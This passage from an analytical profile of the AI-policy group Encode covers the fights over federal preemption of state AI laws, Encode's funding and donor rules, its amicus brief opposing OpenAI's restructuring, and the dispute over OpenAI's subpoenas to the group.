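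Encode says it "built and still run[s]" this coalition. In her interview, Revanur was more modest, saying Encode contributed alongside groups such as ARI. She also said Billen led monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies, which would be a substantial role. But other organisations ran their own campaigns. The privacy group EPIC, for instance, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

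After the moratorium's defeat, Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

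A more difficult proposal for Encode came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but it also included federal safety rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office wrote that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state.

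The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as Illinois, and the same casualty and property damage thresholds in its definition of catastrophic risk. State laws were therefore influencing federal legislation, as Revanur had predicted, but Congress could borrow from them and still prevent states from doing more.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws Encode supports, so the restriction could prevent another state from going further than Illinois. On 19 November 2026, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws.

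By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. Opponents of preemption had held it off for well over a year, but they had not protected every state law. Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original.

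### Objections to the strategy

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi suggested that SB 53 might have passed without Encode, because it was weaker than SB 1047 and new reasoning models had already made legislators more anxious about AI. Revanur called these fair criticisms and said SB 53 was not an "against-all-odds victory". But she argued that SB 1047 had made SB 53 possible, because it had produced a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office and had led Newsom to convene the expert group.

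Her reply is a good defence of SB 1047, though Encode shares the credit for that bill with two other co-sponsors. California would probably have passed some transparency law anyway, since the governor's own experts had recommended one and Anthropic supported SB 53. Encode is more likely to have influenced particular provisions than whether a law passed.

Qureshi also asked whether a weak first law might set a low standard for everyone else. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, raised a similar concern about Illinois's SB 315 in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). He thought the bill was a positive step but feared that its modest requirements could become "locked in as the long-term norm".

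Revanur pointed out that California's failure to require audits had not stopped Illinois from requiring them. She also thought that without SB 53, Congress might have seen no political support for AI safety and passed something worse. New York is evidence against her first point, since it moved closer to California's weaker text. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, argued that adding audits went against the idea of three states following the same framework. A common model can make improvement harder as well as easier, and Illinois succeeded partly because the two most prominent companies did not resist.

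Broad coalitions raise a different problem, because their members may agree only on the least ambitious demands. Revanur answered that it is easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a shared plan, and preemption was such an enemy. She added that allies who have worked together for a year will often accept an explanation of a disputed line instead of abandoning a bill. Encode also limits what it will support, including on free-speech grounds. Revanur's points explain how the coalition could block federal proposals, but they are weaker evidence of whether the same groups would agree on what Congress should pass.

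The objection about speed is harder to answer, because Encode's approach is much better suited to gradual progress than to a sudden crisis. Qureshi asked whether legislation could matter if AI systems matched human abilities within a few years. Revanur replied that Encode handles such uncertainty by trying many approaches at once, and that state governments with some expertise could respond faster than Congress. Yet more than three years will pass between the veto of SB 1047 and the start of the Illinois audit requirement in 2028. Revanur also conceded that states often have less expertise than the federal government and weaker security for sensitive information from AI companies.

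### The September 2026 letter

In May 2026 Revanur still favoured gradual change. "Politics is really all about sequencing," she said, and being too aggressive too early could make things worse. She thought SB 1047 might have done so to some extent, and that even the word "liability" had become politically toxic. But she acknowledged that by 2027 or 2028 the risks might be high enough to require stronger measures, and thought a serious incident, perhaps a cyberattack, could suddenly make them possible.

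Less than four months later, on 16 September, Encode signed a much more demanding letter to Senate leaders. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents, and called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential".

The signatories asked, as a minimum, for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go beyond federal law. The demand for government standards breaks with Encode's approach in the states, where SB 53 and SB 315 let companies write their own safety frameworks. The signatories wanted Congress to take that power away.

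The letter is still compatible with Revanur's position in May, because she had expected a crisis to justify stronger demands. It also weakens the objection that broad coalitions can agree on very little. Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed, although the group was much smaller than the hundreds of allies on Billen's calls. Signing a letter is much easier than negotiating a bill, and Encode has yet to show that it can keep such a coalition together when senators ask for concessions.

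## Encode's funding and its dispute with OpenAI

Encode has named many of its funders but published almost no funding figures. In 2025, after Encode had opposed OpenAI's plan to put its business under for-profit control, OpenAI used the courts to demand a full list of Encode's funders.

### Who pays

Encode Justice's main early funder was Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups. By October 2023 the students also listed America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors as funders. Future Incubator, which the progressive group March On ran with its youth wing, handled the students' money as their fiscal sponsor.

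InfluenceWatch uses these links to place Encode Justice on the left, and accuses it of pushing for "governance and censorship" of AI. The political label is reasonable for 2023, though the profile predates most of Encode's work with conservatives. The accusation of censorship has little support, because none of the activities in the profile (phone banks, school workshops, calls for audits and opposition to facial recognition) would censor anyone.

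Encode's *Donate* page now names seven funders. America's Promise Alliance and the We Are Family Foundation were already on the students' list in 2023. The other five are the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Archewell Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. Omidyar Network and the Princeton Prize no longer appear. Encode gives no amounts or dates, but two of the funders do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the assessment of grant applications for wealthy donors, lists two grants to the group, and Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a third.

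| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 round | $50,000 | March On Foundation, for Encode Justice |
| Future of Life Institute | Published 1 February 2025 | $250,000 | Encode |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 round | $516,000 | Encode AI Corporation |

These total $816,000, all for general support, so Encode could decide how to spend the money. Encode does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, though the fund also planned three themed rounds that year.

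The known money from AI safety donors came after Encode had taken up its new agenda, which weakens the suspicion that such money led the group away from its justice agenda. Encode Justice had already published its joint letter with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, and the two larger grants came after the change of name. The money may still have reinforced the shift, and undated gifts from other donors could change this conclusion.

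### Legal form and lobbying

The group's legal name is now Encode AI Corporation. Congress.wiki, an unofficial site that compiles federal lobbying disclosures, describes it as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. These organisations do not have to name their donors publicly, so Encode has disclosed more than the law requires, but too little for an outsider to work out its budget, its largest donor or how much of its money comes from individuals.

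Encode's *2nd Quarter* (2025), an official disclosure form, reports $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses for April to June 2025. Gandhi and Billen lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the proposed moratorium on state AI laws and the next defence act. They wanted the defence act to cover DARPA's research on AI reliability and to add safeguards against weapons of mass destruction to some Pentagon purchasing rules.

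Encode hired an outside firm, TheGroup DC, that September, and Congress.wiki lists $90,000 across three of the firm's filings. A second firm, HillNorth, reported no spending in its most recent filing. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about 40 times what Encode spent on in-house lobbying in the same quarter of 2025. The federal filings also exclude lobbying in state capitals, where Encode has had its best-known results.

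### Testing the funding rule

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees, and says that staff at all of them have donated and "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated".

The distinction between executives and other employees makes sense if the aim is to avoid taking money from the people who set company policy. It works less well as a test of financial interest, because many employees own shares in their company, and a long-serving engineer may have more at stake than a newly hired executive. Encode does not say on its donation page who counts as an executive or whether it limits the size of an employee's gift.

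The rule has a clearer gap for investors. Both Survival and Flourishing Fund grants came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) identifies him as the lead investor in Anthropic's Series A round. The largest gift to Encode with a published amount therefore came from someone who had invested in a frontier AI company. The rule as written allows this because Tallinn is not an executive there.

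There is no evidence that the investment has influenced Encode. Independent assessors, guided by Tallinn's priorities, recommend the fund's grants, and the 2025 round supported dozens of other organisations. The state laws Encode promotes also bind Anthropic. However, Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the Illinois law, and a company that already follows a practice can benefit when its competitors have to follow it too. A donor who read only Encode's rule would probably assume that it excluded this kind of interest.

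Tallinn has also funded some of Encode's allies. The same 2025 round included $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2026 the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which signed that September's letter to the Senate, received $295,000. Sharing a donor makes these groups a little less independent of each other than they look in a list of signatures, though it does not mean that they take instructions from anyone.

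The connection to Elon Musk is more remote. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and ten years later the institute gave Encode $250,000. The institute's page about the grant does not mention Musk. Encode's rule does not cover a funder's past donors, and such a rule would be hard to apply because foundations rarely trace a particular grant to a particular gift. Encode would have to refuse a direct donation from Musk, however, because he runs xAI, which develops frontier models.

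### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it over its move towards profit-making. In late 2024 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial subsidiary. On 26 December the company announced a plan to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose.

The next day, Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) in the federal court in Oakland. The group asked to support only the part of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction that would stop the restructuring while the case continued. Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

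Encode first had to show why the public interest mattered in a dispute between a billionaire and OpenAI. Courts consider the public interest when an injunction would affect people outside the case. Encode argued that this injunction would, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It added that people could want AI to be safe without believing that it might cause extinction.

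The main legal argument was about directors' duties. Under Delaware law, the directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and they owe no legal duty to the public. Encode gave two examples of what could disappear:

- OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Encode doubted that a company with investors could legally do this.
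- Altman had written that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". A nonprofit that had given up control could not.

Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that OpenAI should not sell at any price. It reasoned that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because OpenAI had warned investors that money might not matter much in a world with AGI. This argument depends on OpenAI's forecast. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually, from several companies, could reasonably put a price on OpenAI's share. The two examples do not depend on that forecast and are more persuasive.

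Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, supported the brief. In a release from Encode, he said that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon its promises when they became inconvenient would set a bad example.

Encode told the court that it was "uniquely qualified" to represent the public interest, citing over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. That claim is hard to reconcile with Revanur's view in 2026 that almost nobody can claim to speak for the people.

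The court accepted the brief, but in March 2025 the judge refused the injunction.

### Not For Private Gain

Encode also took the argument to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing the restructuring. It co-led Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in charge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), another nonprofit, also took part.

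OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a very large stake in the business. Encode lists this among its wins and says it "improved the outcome" by helping to preserve nonprofit governance and get more money for the foundation.

The claim is plausible, but the attorneys general, former OpenAI employees and Musk were also pressing the company. Encode had also changed its standard. In December 2024 it had called control of AGI priceless, but it now counted extra money as part of a good result. The foundation is also not very independent. It shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

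### What the subpoenas asked for

Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI issued two subpoenas in early August 2025, one to Encode and the other to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at dinnertime.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests for documents. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a post very critical of OpenAI, transcribed them. Several concerned Musk directly:

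- any part Musk or his associates had played in founding Encode
- any money from Musk, given "directly or indirectly"
- any involvement by Musk in an open letter that asked OpenAI for transparency
- coordination or communication about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg
- documents about the February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid

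Meta's inclusion is less odd than it looks, because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into that bid.

The other three requests went much further. OpenAI asked for documents showing every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates, and for all documents and communications about OpenAI's own governance and any change to it. While the legislature was still debating SB 53, OpenAI also asked for all documents and communications about the bill "or its potential impact on OpenAI", including, but not only, those that involved Musk.

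### The two sides' accounts

Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before describing the subpoenas on X on 10 October 2025. He told Goldman that he had not wanted the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. In the thread he accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that a subpoena to Encode about Musk and Encode's funders might have been in good faith, but that OpenAI had also sought his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He added that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there.

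Kwon replied the same day. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to support Musk in the case and that its funding had not been "fully disclosed". He thought it strange for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had already described the company's effort as an attempt to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

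Kwon also called subpoenas a routine step. In a second post he said a request for "all" documents was standard language, which lawyers on both sides would negotiate down. He said OpenAI's law firm had told him that someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery, and that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards.

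That last claim is misleading. While the bill was pending, OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important requirements. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition but was still lobbying against the bill.

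Encode gave OpenAI none of the documents it requested. Calvin said Encode had no documents about funding from Musk and had filed an objection to handing over its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon similarly said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the period for gathering evidence had since closed. OpenAI did not ask a judge to enforce the request, evidently because it did not think the documents were important enough.

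Kwon was right that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode stated in the brief that only Encode and its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for it. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, cited this statement in reply to Kwon. But the statement covers only money given for the brief, so a donor could still have paid Encode's general costs. Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic is also the sort of commercial connection Kwon said he was looking for, although the subpoena named neither Tallinn nor Anthropic.

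None of this justifies the request about SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's grant was already public six months before the subpoena, and identifying donors does not require a lobbyist's messages to legislators. Page pointed out that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to a case, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing one. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment in its counterclaims, so it could seek relevant evidence from outsiders, but Page thought its requests had to be narrow. Page had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter and was not a neutral observer.

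The choice of targets supports Page's view. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas. According to Page, LASST, the Midas Project and the campaign group Eko had not filed briefs in Musk's case but had campaigned against the restructuring. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him.

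It is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests, which makes that explanation harder to accept.

The critics included Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. He thought OpenAI should fight Musk in public and work constructively on bills like SB 53, and he warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

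The dispute initially took up Encode's time and worried its staff. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that they feared their conversations with legislators would leak and had to take new security measures. But Calvin's thread received six million views, and Revanur thought many people in AI first heard of Encode because of it.

### Did Encode give in?

Encode later published a much gentler statement on X. Qureshi read parts of it back to Revanur in the same interview. In it, Encode called it reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion, said the company wanted to be a force for good and was "criticized disproportionately", and described the company's success as critical to American dominance. Qureshi thought Encode sounded intimidated and seemed to be trying to appease OpenAI.

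Revanur answered that the statement also said OpenAI had fallen well below the standards it should hold itself to. She had wanted to publicise one serious incident without ending the relationship, because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington whenever it worked on a bill. She said relations had since improved.

Her defence reasonably explains the tone. A group that negotiates legislation cannot treat the largest companies as permanent enemies, and Encode could accept that OpenAI had grounds to ask about Musk while objecting to the request about SB 53. But the line praising OpenAI's importance to American dominance had nothing to do with the subpoenas, and is hard to see as anything but a concession.

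Revanur felt vindicated when OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and its third-party audits, which the company had opposed during the SB 53 negotiations. She gave Encode's approach only part of the credit. She thought OpenAI's researchers had begun to notice and challenge the company's political work, and that the company had seen its hostility to regulation fail as the public turned against AI. She also believed companies were more willing to listen to critics who acted in good faith. Two of these three explanations involve pressure on OpenAI, so its support for the Illinois bill helps justify Calvin's thread at least as much as it does the softer statement that followed.
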